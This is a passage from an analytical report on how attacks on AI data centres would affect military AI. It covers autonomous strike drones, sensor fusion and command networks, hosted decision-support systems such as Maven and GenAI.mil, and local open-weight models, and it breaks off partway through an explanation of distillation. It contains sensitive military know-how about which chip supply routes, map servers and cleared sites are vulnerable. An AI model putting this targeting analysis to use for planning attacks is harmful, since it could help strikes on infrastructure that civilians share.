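The same module can support quite different degrees of human control, so finding one in a drone does not show whether the drone picks its own targets. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence took apart an earlier Russian drone, the V2U, and found a Jetson Orin on a Chinese carrier board. The module compared live camera frames with stored terrain so that the drone could fly through satellite jamming. Russia later tested self-targeting on the V2U for several months before it began flying AI-guided Molniyas in May 2026. On some V2U flights, however, a person picked the target and the software only steered the last stretch.

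Ukraine may have used such drones earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) passes on an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024.

The degree of autonomy matters much more for the laws of war than for the effect of a compute strike. A drone without an antenna can't communicate with a data centre. Whether its software selected a propane tank or followed a stored route, everything it used was on board at take-off. The drones could therefore still have flown on 6 July if every AI data centre in Russia had been destroyed on 5 July.

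### What these drones need from outside

These drones need chips, and neither Russia nor Ukraine makes all of its own. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* covers 705 AI-related components from recovered Russian drones and other unmanned systems. American companies supplied 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory, while China supplied less than 9 per cent of all the components. Nvidia doesn't sell the Jetson in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). Ukrainian investigators have found it in four families of Russian weapon. The one inside a new cruise missile dates from March 2025, and Ukraine added it to its public database in August 2026. Ukraine has a similar weakness, since China bans the sale of key drone components to it.

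A rival that wanted to stop Russia from building these drones would therefore do better to cut off the resale trade than to strike Russian data centres. Cutting off the trade would have a slower effect, because it would limit future production without affecting the drones already built.

The drones also depend on maps made elsewhere. Someone has to gather the satellite images and, for long-range attacks, plan a route around the air defences. A Lyutyi operator told Bondar that he usually receives a minute-by-minute mission plan of 15 to 20 pages, prepared by people he doesn't know. Some of that work probably runs on servers in larger data centres, so a strike that hit them might disrupt long-range attacks without affecting quadcopters at the front. Images already on the drones would stay useful until the ground no longer matched them.

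Most of the drones still need an operator, at least until they lock on to a target. Irina Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone and missile maker Fire Point, says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that a human should make the final decision. Another expert warned there that a drone left to itself for 200 kilometres could endanger friendly troops or civilians after a system error. Operators of short-range drones usually work from near the front over a radio link or a cable, and losing a distant data centre would not break that connection. New operators can learn the AI functions in between half an hour and a day.

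Of the things these drones need, new models are what a compute strike is most directly meant to cut off. Developers have to retrain their models to limit drift. But the models are small, and more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026). An attacker who destroyed a few very large sites would probably miss most of the computers these companies use.

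The evidence suggests that a rival's forces would keep fighting with these drones much as before. That evidence is indirect, because neither army has lost a training cluster in this war, but it is fairly strong that the drones don't use one in flight. Armies use up drones quickly, so the existing stock would not last long, but a factory that still has a copy of the model can load it on to as many new drones as it has chips for.

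## Sensor fusion and command networks

A drone that can hit a gun unaided is of little use if it is sent to the wrong place. Commanders decide where to send it using the picture that sensor fusion produces, and a command network is the software that displays this picture and carries their orders back. Fusion needs a machine that several sensors can send data to, so an attack on data centres could disrupt fusion more than it disrupts the drones, depending on how big that machine has to be and where armies put it.

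### From many reports to one picture

Suppose two reconnaissance drones film the same lorry from different sides. Each drone's recognition model detects the lorry and produces a short record with the type of object, its position in the camera frame, the time, and a confidence score. A radar would produce a similar record with a distance and a bearing.

The software then converts the lorry's place in the frame into a position on the force's shared map grid. To do this, it needs the drone's position and height and the camera's direction. Any error in these becomes an error in the lorry's position, so jamming satellite navigation makes the map less accurate even when every computer works.

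Next the software has to decide whether the drones saw one lorry or two. A simple test compares the distance D between the two reported positions with the typical errors of the reports, σ₁ and σ₂, and treats them as one object if

D² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) < k

where k is a threshold that the designer chooses, often between about 4 and 10. If the reports lie 15 metres apart and their typical errors are 20 and 10 metres, the left side is 225 / 500, or 0.45, and the software merges them. If they lay 100 metres apart, it would be 20, and the map would show two lorries. Merging gives the more precise report more weight. Here the merged position lies 3 metres from the better report, and its typical error is about 9 metres, smaller than either drone's own. A wrong decision at this stage can lead a commander to send two drones after one lorry, or to miss a lorry altogether.

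The merged object becomes a track with a number and an estimated speed and direction. The software predicts where the lorry will be when the next report arrives, then uses that report to correct the estimate. It also sends the track to everyone who needs it, so a drone pilot and an artillery crew see the same lorry under the same number.

This last step can fail even when the others work. Tyler Sweatt, a US Army veteran and chief executive of the software company Second Front Systems, told The Washington Times (2026) that his outpost in eastern Afghanistan received sensors disguised as rocks in 2006. About two days later, the outpost got into a gunfight. A day and a half after that, he got a phone call warning that people were coming to attack. The sensors had worked, but their data had first gone to the United States for processing.

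| Step | What the machine needs | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | One sensor's data and a small model | On the sensor |
| Place on the grid | The sensor's own position and direction | On the sensor or a forward node |
| Match reports | Reports from at least two sensors | Any machine that both sensors can reach, usually a forward node |
| Keep a track | The recent history of reports | A forward node, or a regional server for objects that pass from one unit's area to another's |
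| Share | Links to the users and one numbering scheme | A forward node for nearby units, a regional or national server for the whole force |

None of these steps needs the computing power of a data centre. Larger servers help when many units want the same picture, or when analysts search months of stored tracks for patterns across a theatre.

### Why the video stays near the front

Much of this division of labour depends on bandwidth. If each video feed needs 10 megabits per second and each Starlink terminal can send 10 to 30, as noted earlier, 500 drones sending video would need 5 gigabits per second, or about 170 to 500 terminals. Kaluderovic accepts that no commander would watch every feed, so this is an upper limit.

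If each drone instead runs its recognition model on board and sends ten 200-byte detections a second, it transmits 16,000 bits per second, and all 500 drones together transmit 8 megabits per second. The traffic falls by a factor of about 600 and fits on one terminal, though only just at the slow end of the range, because encryption, retransmission and the drones' status messages also take up capacity. If a forward node merged all these reports into 1,000 tracks and sent a 200-byte update on each track once a second, the link to higher headquarters would carry 1.6 megabits per second.

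Matching detections to tracks also takes little computing. Comparing 5,000 detections a second with 1,000 tracks takes five million comparisons a second. Even at a hundred operations each, that is 500 million operations a second, which a laptop can manage. Recognising objects in the video takes far more computing, but the drones have already done that. A node mostly brings the reports together in one place, which is the main reason to expect fusion over a small area to survive the loss of large data centres.

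When a force sends detections instead of video, the record contains only what the model recognised. If the enemy introduces a decoy that fools the model, nobody further up can catch the mistake by looking at the footage. Forces that save bandwidth this way depend more on keeping their recognition models up to date.

Distance is a weaker reason for moving computers closer to the front. Kaluderovic writes that a data centre in Virginia could not command a swarm in the Indo-Pacific at machine speed. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip of some 25,000 kilometres between Virginia and the waters around Taiwan takes at least an eighth of a second. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 2.5 metres in that time. The delay might matter in the final approach, which the onboard computer handles, but it hardly matters when a commander is telling the drone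 which valley to search. Real networks are slower than this minimum, but the more serious problem is that such a long link can become congested or fail.

### Command networks and forward nodes in service

Ukraine's command network is Delta, which shows reports from drones, sensors and soldiers on a shared digital map. Early in 2023 the Ukrainian government allowed the defence ministry to host Delta's cloud components abroad, to protect them from missiles and cyberattacks. This doesn't establish where any particular server is now. Hosting them abroad makes the connection from the front more important.

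The US Army is replacing its separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with one, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). Major General Patrick Ellis, whose 4th Infantry Division tested it, described a stack of "transport, integration, data, and applications" (*Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6*, DVIDS, the US military's media service). Fusion happens mostly in the data layer. According to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), Anduril, an American arms maker, leads that work and, with Palantir, supplies an "edge-to-cloud" data mesh. The phrase implies that machines at every level, from vehicles to data centres, hold and exchange data.

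The Army tried NGC2 at division level in a ten-day exercise in the Californian desert in July 2026. *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale* (Terrill, 2026) reports about 10,000 participants. Ellis afterwards called the system "functional but not optimized", a more modest verdict than the Army's headline that it was ready to scale. The Army has asked for $904 million to develop it in 2027. By September, III Armored Corps in Texas was receiving a baseline version (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*), and in October the Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million to write more applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

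Official statements describe NGC2's links more clearly than its servers. DVIDS's *Army leaders* (2026) lists private 5G, satellites and ground links as ways for NGC2 to keep data moving. Several kinds of link protect a unit against jamming, but they help after the loss of a server only if another server has the same software and data. The most useful evidence would be an exercise in which the Army switched off the cloud part of NGC2 and kept the radios running.

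Company statements provide some evidence that the software can run both in data centres and in the field. In a press release, Oracle (2024) said that Anduril would deploy Lattice, its command software, in Oracle's isolated cloud data centres and on portable equipment, and would pair Oracle's cloud with Menace, Anduril's family of rugged mobile command posts. Anduril networked several of these command posts in Steel Knight, a US Marine Corps exercise. *Anduril Showcases Advanced Edge Computing and Communications* (ASDNews, 2025), which reads like the company's own announcement, claims that the command posts combined sensor data into a real-time picture of the sea in disconnected places. If so, all five steps of fusion ran without a distant data centre, but Anduril had good reason to describe the exercise favourably.

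On 30 June 2026 Anduril and Amazon showed a version that puts Amazon's Outposts equipment inside a Menace unit. Outposts lets customers run applications and store data on site with the same tools they use in Amazon's cloud. The companies say the underlying technologies are already in use in war (DefenseScoop, 2026), but it is unclear whether that means the combined product or only its parts. Google Cloud says its appliance processed air-defence data without a connection during Mobility Guardian, an Air Force exercise, and that its language models transcribed and translated for the crews. However, the collaboration platform Google describes was cleared only for the Pentagon's least sensitive class of data, and a real air picture would need a much higher clearance.

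Ships have the strongest reason to carry their own servers, since they may have to stop transmitting to avoid detection. The Washington Times reports that Armada, a San Francisco company, has fielded its Galleon, a data centre in a container, as an intelligence server aboard a US warship. Official statements support this less strongly than the company's do. Rear Admiral Carlos Sardiello, who commands US naval forces around Latin America, said after an exercise with a Galleon in 2025 that "modular data centers and edge computing" help the Navy to operate securely at sea. He was praising this type of equipment in general and did not say how many Galleons the Navy has or which functions would stop without them.

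Dan Wright, Armada's chief executive, says that the United States should "stockpile AI in a box" around the world, as it stockpiles missiles. Armada sells the boxes, so Wright has a commercial interest in the idea. But an attack on data centres at home would not reach containers abroad that already held software and weights, and a force could use them to replace some of what it lost.

A node in a container can still depend on a distant data centre in less obvious ways. If staff log in through a central service, or if the software has to check its licence with the vendor, the node may not start after a restart. In TechRadar's *‘Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity’*, Andreas Hellander, chief executive of Scaleout, whose drone software appeared in the previous section, says that his platform needs neither a licence check nor a lasting connection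 to a public cloud. Buyers could test any node for such dependence by disconnecting it from the network and restarting it.

### What units lost when the connection failed

The largest unplanned test came on 24 July 2025. At 22:41, Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote on Telegram that Starlink was down across the entire front. Ukraine had by then received more than 50,000 terminals. Tens of thousands of users around the world lost their connection, and SpaceX blamed a failure in the software services that run its core network. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Starlink back online overnight* (2025), service returned to all areas between about 00:35 and 01:05.

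Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications* (2025), which carries a Reuters report, gives three accounts of the two-and-a-half-hour outage. Brovdi said combat missions went ahead without video feeds and crews used strike drones for reconnaissance. An anonymous drone commander said his unit had to postpone several operations. Oleksandr Dmitriev, the founder of OCHI, a system that centralizes feeds from thousands of drone crews, said that without the internet "the ability to conduct combat operations is practically gone".

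Brovdi's and Dmitriev's accounts conflict less than they seem to. Crews near the front have their own radio links or cables, so they could go on attacking, but headquarters could no longer watch the feeds or combine them. Dmitriev's system exists to provide that combined view, so it is natural that he saw an almost total loss, and he was also arguing for local networks that don't need the internet. The postponed operations suggest that the disruption was somewhere between what the two accounts describe, but the report gives no count of them.

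A night-time outage of 150 minutes is a mild test. Tracks of moving vehicles would have expired early in it, since a lorry driving at ten metres a second can be three kilometres from its last known position after five minutes. The recorded positions of dug-in guns and command posts stay accurate for much longer. Kaluderovic predicts that Ukraine's way of fighting would collapse within days if it lost these links permanently, but neither this outage nor a shorter one in September 2025 lasted long enough to test that. Ukrainian forces, which use Starlink to coordinate artillery as well as to fly drones, said the September outage had seriously complicated operations, according to Euromaidan Press' *Frontline without internet* (2025).

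Scaleout has run a more controlled test with the Swedish Air Force. According to Tom's Hardware, two ground nodes ran detection models under a control program in the cloud. ALPHA was at an air base with a stable link, and BRAVO was in a laboratory in Uppsala, where the company first degraded its connection and then cut it. BRAVO kept detecting objects at full frame rate, selecting images that would be useful for training, and storing its results. When the link returned, it sent them in order of priority, starting with the signal that it was still running, followed by critical alerts.

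The trial is decent evidence that the first step of fusion continues without the cloud, although the description comes from Scaleout's own post and a laboratory has steady power and no enemy. It is no evidence for the later steps, because BRAVO's detections stayed in its own memory while it was offline, so nobody could match them with ALPHA's. Hellander says more generally in his TechRadar interview that a disconnected drone loses "external context, new instructions and fleet coordination", and that targeting from a partial or stale picture is risky.

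### A cut link and a destroyed cluster

Almost all this evidence concerns broken connections, whereas a compute strike would destroy machines, and the effect on a unit depends on which ones.

| What is lost | What a front-line unit notices in the first hours | What ends the problem | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link to a server | No shared picture beyond the local node | The jamming stops or the service returns | Starlink outages, exercises, company trials |
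| The server that runs the picture | Much the same, for every unit that used it | Another server with the same software | Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres, with no military failure made public |
| A training cluster, with that server intact | Nothing | A new cluster, or rented computing elsewhere | None from a war |

A unit at the front can't tell whether its server has been destroyed or is just out of reach, so outages and disconnection trials are a fair guide to the first hours after an attack on a command network's server. If Scaleout had deleted its cloud program instead of cutting the line, BRAVO would have behaved the same at first, but it would later have had nothing to reconnect to. Hellander says his system can assign nodes to another collection point if one disappears, and a force would need that kind of spare capacity.

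Rebuilding the live picture would probably be quick once a spare server was running, because sensors would still be sending reports and the map of moving vehicles is never more than a few minutes old. The archive is harder to replace. If the only copy of two years of tracks was in the building, analysts could no longer tell which roads the enemy's supply lorries normally use. An army that sends raw video to a central data centre for automated recognition would lose that too. Losing only a training cluster would damage neither the live picture nor an archive kept elsewhere, so the outages are a poor guide to that kind of strike.

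### How much to keep at the centre

An army can reduce this exposure by letting local commanders decide more for themselves, and AI could lead it to centralize or to delegate. With good software, a central staff can handle far more reports than it could unaided, which makes it tempting to run everything from one place. The same software on a forward node gives a battalion some of the abilities of a larger headquarters.

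*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026), published by the RAND Corporation in January, covers quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and attack against defence in cyberspace. David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, who co-wrote it, elsewhere propose riding out the race for superintelligence instead of sabotaging it. The paper recommends that the US military use AI in ways that favour "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". Under mission command, a commander states the aim and subordinates work out how to achieve it. A force that fights this way needs the central picture of the battlefield less often, so it should lose less when a server or a link fails.

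The recommendation rests on a conceptual framework for how AI might change war, not on a trial. It is consistent with Hellander's preference for central coordination when a connection exists and limited local authority when it doesn't. Another think-tank report, CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, reaches a similar position based on China's threat to American command networks. It favours small staffs with AI tools over large central ones, and calls for people who can take over if the networks fail.

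China may find this harder. RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command* (2026), a study of Chinese military writings, finds that some Chinese researchers want mission command for future wars, but that it conflicts with Beijing's preference for central political control. If that preference prevails, Chinese units might have the nodes to carry on alone but not the permission. Losing a command server would then hurt them more than one would expect from their hardware.

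## Decision-support systems served from data centres

Decision-support systems sort intelligence, propose targets or draft plans for human staff. Merging sensor tracks takes little computing, but the newest systems also use large language models, which are far too big to run on a drone and usually run on servers in data centres. An attack on data centres would therefore affect their users more than it would affect drone crews. Most of the public evidence is American.

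### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon's main AI platform for command and targeting is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, begun in 2017. It gathers drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and maps in one interface. Recognition models mark objects in the images, and an analyst can then select a target, compare ways of attacking it and follow the result without changing systems. The platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, a report on remarks by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

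Language models do a different job in Maven, mostly with text. EuroZprávy.cz's *Pentagon trucuje. Nedostal plný přístup k AI od Anthropicu, tak se pomstil*, which relays BBC reporting, describes analysts who collected satellite and drone images in Maven and had Claude process the information to identify possible targets. They also used its output in short briefings for senior commanders. If the language model failed, the map and the marked objects could still be available as long as the servers holding them were intact.

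The American war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was Maven's largest test so far. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports officials' claims that they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, and that the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 500 targets a day in the first four days and about 320 a day afterwards. The officials were promoting the system and did not estimate how many of these targets their staff would have found and struck without it.

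Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered that it become a programme of record, with a regular place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands. Previously only some had access, and only through the secret network. The Marines will have unclassified, secret and top secret versions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*.

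Maven used Claude as its language model until this year. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, now says it was a mistake for the department to be "solely reliant on one model". He told reporters in September that all the Maven work had moved off Claude months earlier and that its users had ChatGPT and Grok instead (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said users prefer the replacements, but he is a party to the dispute with Anthropic, so that claim deserves some skepticism.

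The change shows that Maven can lose its language model and keep working. But the Pentagon had months to prepare, and the data centres that run the replacements were undamaged. A strike on data centres might come without notice and hit several vendors' servers together, in which case having several models would help only if they ran in different places.

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is a Pentagon portal through which about three million military and civilian staff and contractors can use commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Versions of ChatGPT and Grok followed on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Department of War has certified the portal's tools for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information, so staff can't use them for secret intelligence. They can use them for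 planning, policy, logistics and administration.

The GenAI.mil portal had almost 1.7 million users by July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reports 1.5 million *daily* users in June, which is hard to believe. AFCEA's *GenAI.mil*, an article sponsored by Google, cites the defence secretary's figure of 77 million prompts in the first half-year, or about 420,000 a day on average. Usage was growing, but probably not enough for 1.5 million people to be asking questions every day. The 1.5 million more likely counts everyone who has ever logged in.

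Losing GenAI.mil would mostly mean more time spent on paperwork. Jonathan Hudgins, a Google manager and Air Force reservist, says in the AFCEA article that administration takes two to three hours of a service member's day and that the tools are reducing that time. An anonymous official was less impressed and told Vincent that with a paid Claude account at home he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil wasn't connected to his email. Losing a service that officers open in a separate window is less disruptive than losing one their other software depends on, though the Pentagon plans to integrate GenAI.mil more closely.

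### Where the models run

GenAI.mil's Gemini runs on Google's authorised commercial cloud, according to Google Cloud (2025). Google separates the government's work from other customers' work mostly by software rather than in a government-only cloud. This helps the military get new models quickly, and Gemini 3.5 Flash reached GenAI.mil on the day the public got it. Google can presumably also move the work among many buildings. But an attacker who hit one of those buildings to hurt the Pentagon would hit civilian customers too.

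Separate agreements cover classified work. Noury (2026), in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*, lists seven companies that agreed in May to put their systems on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which are for classified information: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*, adds Oracle, which says it runs ten cloud regions (groups of data centres that each serve one area) for the US government and its customers, some of them cleared for top secret work.

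Microsoft and Amazon also keep regions for the Pentagon alone, according to The Intercept. Google offers the Pentagon either its general cloud or air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the public internet, depending on how sensitive the data are. An air gap protects a network against hackers but not missiles. Maven's unclassified, secret and top secret versions presumably need separate installations, but public sources don't show which sites host them or how many spare copies exist. The number of copies matters more than the number of servers, because a thousand servers in one building can all fail at once.

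The Pentagon seems to want more copies outside the big data centres. James Mazol, a deputy to Michael, said in September that the department was asking Congress to fund an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned data centres run by contractors, with computing in the most important theatres and in containers near the front. The forward nodes described in the previous section already run fusion software, and some carry small language models, but the Arsenal had no funding when Mazol described it. Front-line headquarters may not have their own copies of the models behind Maven.

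The Pentagon's next joint cloud contract would also spread the risk across distant sites. Herzinger (2026), in *Gathering Clouds*, writes that its solicitation requires each provider to keep data centres at least 400 miles apart on separate power grids, and asks for services that keep working after a catastrophic failure of part of the infrastructure. Herzinger works for Microsoft, which would gain from such contracts, but the requirements are in a government document. Today's systems may fall well short of them. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, thinks the Pentagon has not yet fully applied the same approach to AI data centres.

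An army can also lose a hosted service without an attack. Israel's Unit 8200, a signals intelligence unit, reportedly used Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls and to run an OpenAI language model. Microsoft cut off the unit's access in 2025, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. If Israel published what the unit could no longer do immediately afterwards, that would be better evidence of its dependence on the service than most of what officials say about their own systems.

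### Locally hosted models in China

Chinese forces may depend less on commercial clouds, because DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, publishes the weights of its models. Any unit with suitable servers can run its own copy without the company's service. In October 2025 Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records and found that about a dozen tenders from the People's Liberation Army that year mentioned DeepSeek, while only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen models. The state arms maker Norinco had also shown a vehicle that it said used DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based planning system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds.

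None of this shows what Chinese units use in combat roles. A tender shows only that an office wanted something, and a patent may describe a machine that nobody has built. Reuters could not confirm that all the products existed. The speed claimed for assessing 10,000 scenarios would also be of little use if the assessments were poor.

DeepSeek's large models of early 2025 have 671 billion weights, which take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each. A server with eight Nvidia H800 chips, the type DeepSeek used, has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so two such servers can hold the full model. Smaller versions need less hardware. An army could keep copies in dozens of ordinary basements, and a strike on DeepSeek's training cluster would affect none of them. It isn't public whether the People's Liberation Army has spread its copies out this way or put them in a few central command sites.

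### Whether one strike could take both

Much of the disagreement about decision-support systems arises because training and inference sometimes take place in the same buildings. The Intercept reports that Anthropic built Claude partly with 500,000 chips at one very large Amazon site, which is separate from the cloud regions Amazon reserves for the Pentagon. An attack on that site would probably leave those regions running, but a strike on one of the new campuses meant for both training and inference could stop both.

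AI computing is concentrated by country and increasingly by site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and a colleague, lists 500 large systems, using data published by Epoch AI, a research institute. The United States had about 75 per cent of these systems' combined computing performance and China about 15 per cent. The largest system in March 2025 had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts. The performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months.

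Those figures are old for this field, and the list covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. Companies advertise their biggest clusters and rarely mention the small ones, so the list probably exaggerates concentration. A country that lost its five largest sites might lose most of its ability to train the next model but keep most of its chips. No public dataset seems good enough to estimate what share China would keep.

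Most of the surviving chips could switch to inference, because training and inference use the same kind of arithmetic and graphics processors bought for one can do the other. An operator would stop the training run, copy the model's weights on to the machines and start the software that answers requests. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which can be copied over a link of 100 gigabits per second in 80 seconds.

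Switching servers from running models to training them is harder than the reverse, because servers bought to run models in scattered buildings may lack the fast links that a large training run needs. Destroying the biggest clusters would therefore hurt the development of new models more than the use of existing ones.

Most ordinary data centres lack the power and cooling for large AI models. A rack of AI chips can draw over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack in a conventional data centre. Converting such buildings may be impractical, according to a Modern War Institute article. Operators could put fewer AI servers in each old rack, but they would first have to obtain the servers.

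For military users, getting approval may take longer than the engineering. Stanley says that approval to operate a system on the Pentagon's networks can take up to 18 months, though the Pentagon is reviewing the process. In a war, officials would surely skip some steps. Even so, a commercial cluster is unlikely to have the guards, cleared staff and network links that secret data require. Mazol says the Pentagon can't train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, and calls secure computing one of its biggest challenges. Maven's reserve is therefore only the computing that is both intact and cleared for classified data, which is much less than the country's total.

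### How many servers the users need

A rough calculation helps to decide whether a shortage of chips would stop these services. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If U people each send q queries a day and each query takes t tokens, the average demand D in tokens a second is

D = U × q × t / 86,400

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Take a million users, 20 queries each and 2,000 tokens a query, all of which are assumptions. D is then about 463,000 tokens a second. Dividing by the speed r of one server gives the number of servers.

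The value of r comes from figures DeepSeek published in early 2025 for its own service. One server with eight H800 chips wrote about 14,800 tokens a second and could read text several times faster, so counting every token as a written one overstates the hardware needed. Newer chips are faster, but the models in military use may also be larger, so the table includes a pessimistic case at one-tenth of this speed.

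| Case | Assumptions | Tokens per second | Servers at 14,800 tokens/s | Servers at 1,480 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported use | 77 million prompts over 182 days, 2,000 tokens each | 9,800 | 1 | 7 |
| Base case | 1 million users, 20 queries a day, 2,000 tokens each | 463,000 | 32 | 313 |
| Base case at peak | Three times the average | 1.39 million | 94 | 939 |
| Base case with agents | Adds 100,000 agents doing 20 tasks a day at 200,000 tokens each | 5.09 million | 345 | 3,441 |
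| Agents at peak | Three times the average | 15.3 million | 1,033 | 10,323 |

The factor of three for peak hours assumes that people do a day's work in eight hours. Agents raise the total much more, because they reread long documents and call the model many times per task. The number of agents comes from Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026), which reports that users had built more than 100,000 by April. Their workload is a guess, and probably a high one, because most people who build an agent don't use it 20 times a day, and Hudgins describes the current agents as generally low-risk and administrative.

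The base case assumes about 47 times as many queries as people sent in GenAI.mil's first half-year. Maven's text is also a modest load. At 700 tokens a page, 6 million pages a day come to about 49,000 tokens a second, which four servers could handle at the faster speed. Maven's images and video would add to this, but there is no public figure for how much.

A server of this kind needs about 10 kilowatts. The base case would therefore need about a third of a megawatt, and the case with agents at peak about 10 megawatts, half of what the Modern War Institute article gives for a conventional data centre. At the faster speed, the base case needs about 250 chips and the case with agents at peak about 8,300. At the slower speed, the heaviest case needs about 83,000. If a country had a million AI chips and lost nine in ten, that case would use most of the 100,000 left.

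Based on this estimate, a large country that lost its biggest sites would probably still have enough chips to run its armed forces' chatbots and document readers, unless heavy use of agents spread through the whole force. A shortage of cleared sites, spare copies or working connections could still stop the services.

### Iran's attacks on the Gulf data centres

Iran's strikes on three Amazon sites are the only wartime attacks on commercial data centres with a reasonably full public account. On 1 March Shahed drones hit the two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby seems to have damaged the one in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. Banking and food-delivery apps failed, and the Emirati sites were still not working normally on 11 March, according to Just Security.

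Cloud companies divide a region into availability zones, sets of buildings with separate power, so that customers can survive the loss of one. Herzinger writes that the attacks took several zones offline at once, though the plan allowed for losing only one. The providers then moved work to other regions, which he treats as proof that cloud computing can recover from attack. The outage is also evidence that customers who had prepared only for an ordinary accident lost their service for a time. Fires at South Korean data centres in 2022 and 2025 disrupted hundreds of government services without any attack, which suggests that governments often prepare for less than they should.

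No public source shows whether the attacks interrupted military AI. Iran's state television said the aim was to identify the sites' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Neither The Intercept nor the lawyers at Just Security found information on whether any armed force used the sites. American rules require cloud contractors to store Pentagon data in the United States unless the servers are on Pentagon premises or an official authorises an exception, so the most sensitive American work was probably elsewhere. But the rules cover only storage, so some units could still have run models in the Gulf to save time. Gulf armies may also have had data there.

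The American campaign did not visibly stop after the data centres were attacked. Officials claim that American forces struck more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, which included the day of the attacks, and the forces struck about 11,000 more over the next 34 days. This is weak evidence that Maven survived the loss of a data centre, because Maven may never have used those buildings. The daily rate of strikes fell, but that isn't evidence of damage, since a campaign usually hits its prepared list of targets first.

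Iran's operations would be a better guide to the effect on a weaker side, but its drones are a poor test of AI. A basic Shahed flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch, so Iran could keep launching them without any working data centre. Iran attacked Oracle's site in Dubai after thousands of American strikes. To learn more, analysts would need to know whether American or Israeli strikes destroyed data centres that Iranian drone units relied on, and then compare the frequency and accuracy of those units' attacks before and after.

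### What would stop at once

A strike that destroyed only training clusters would stop none of the functions described here on the first day. GenAI.mil would still answer questions and Maven would still process reports. These functions could be disrupted if the destroyed campus also served military users, or if the attacker went on to hit the classified cloud regions.

In that case headquarters would first lose anything that had no running copy elsewhere. Without the language models, staff would have to read the reports themselves, and most of the 6 million pages a day would go unread. Automated marking of satellite images would also stop if it ran in the same place. If the servers that hold Maven's shared data went too, commanders would lose the common map, the list of targets under review and the record of which targets had already been struck. Aircraft could still carry out existing orders,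 but new targets would arrive more slowly.

Staff can work without Maven, as they did before 2017, but this is getting harder. The Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for situation reports with a Maven application, and Stanley wants to add logistics, munitions stocks and supply chains to the system. An officer who joined last year may never have used the older tools. A small model on a local server could take over some of the reading, though probably not the shared map.

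Outsiders can't work out from user numbers or target counts how large the loss would be. They could judge it better if umpires ran the exercise suggested for NGC2 on Maven, with the servers off and the radios on, and counted the targets a headquarters processed each day and the mistakes it made. The results of the Pentagon's own tests of switching to a backup site would help nearly as much. For China, even a reliable count of the sites that run its military's language models would improve on what is public now.

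## Distilled and open-weight models on local hardware

A headquarters that lost its hosted language model could switch to another model running on its own hardware. The substitute would usually be smaller, open-weight (meaning anyone may download and run it), or both. How much the staff lost by switching would depend on their work and on whether someone had installed the substitute before the attack.

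As the first section mentioned, developers fit a large model's abilities on to a small machine by distillation, quantization or both.

### Distillation

In the simplest version, developers send many prompts to a large model, the teacher, and save its answers. They then train a small model, the student, to write the same answers. A language model gives a probability to every token it could write next, so the training lowers the loss

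L = −Σₜ log p_S(yₜ)

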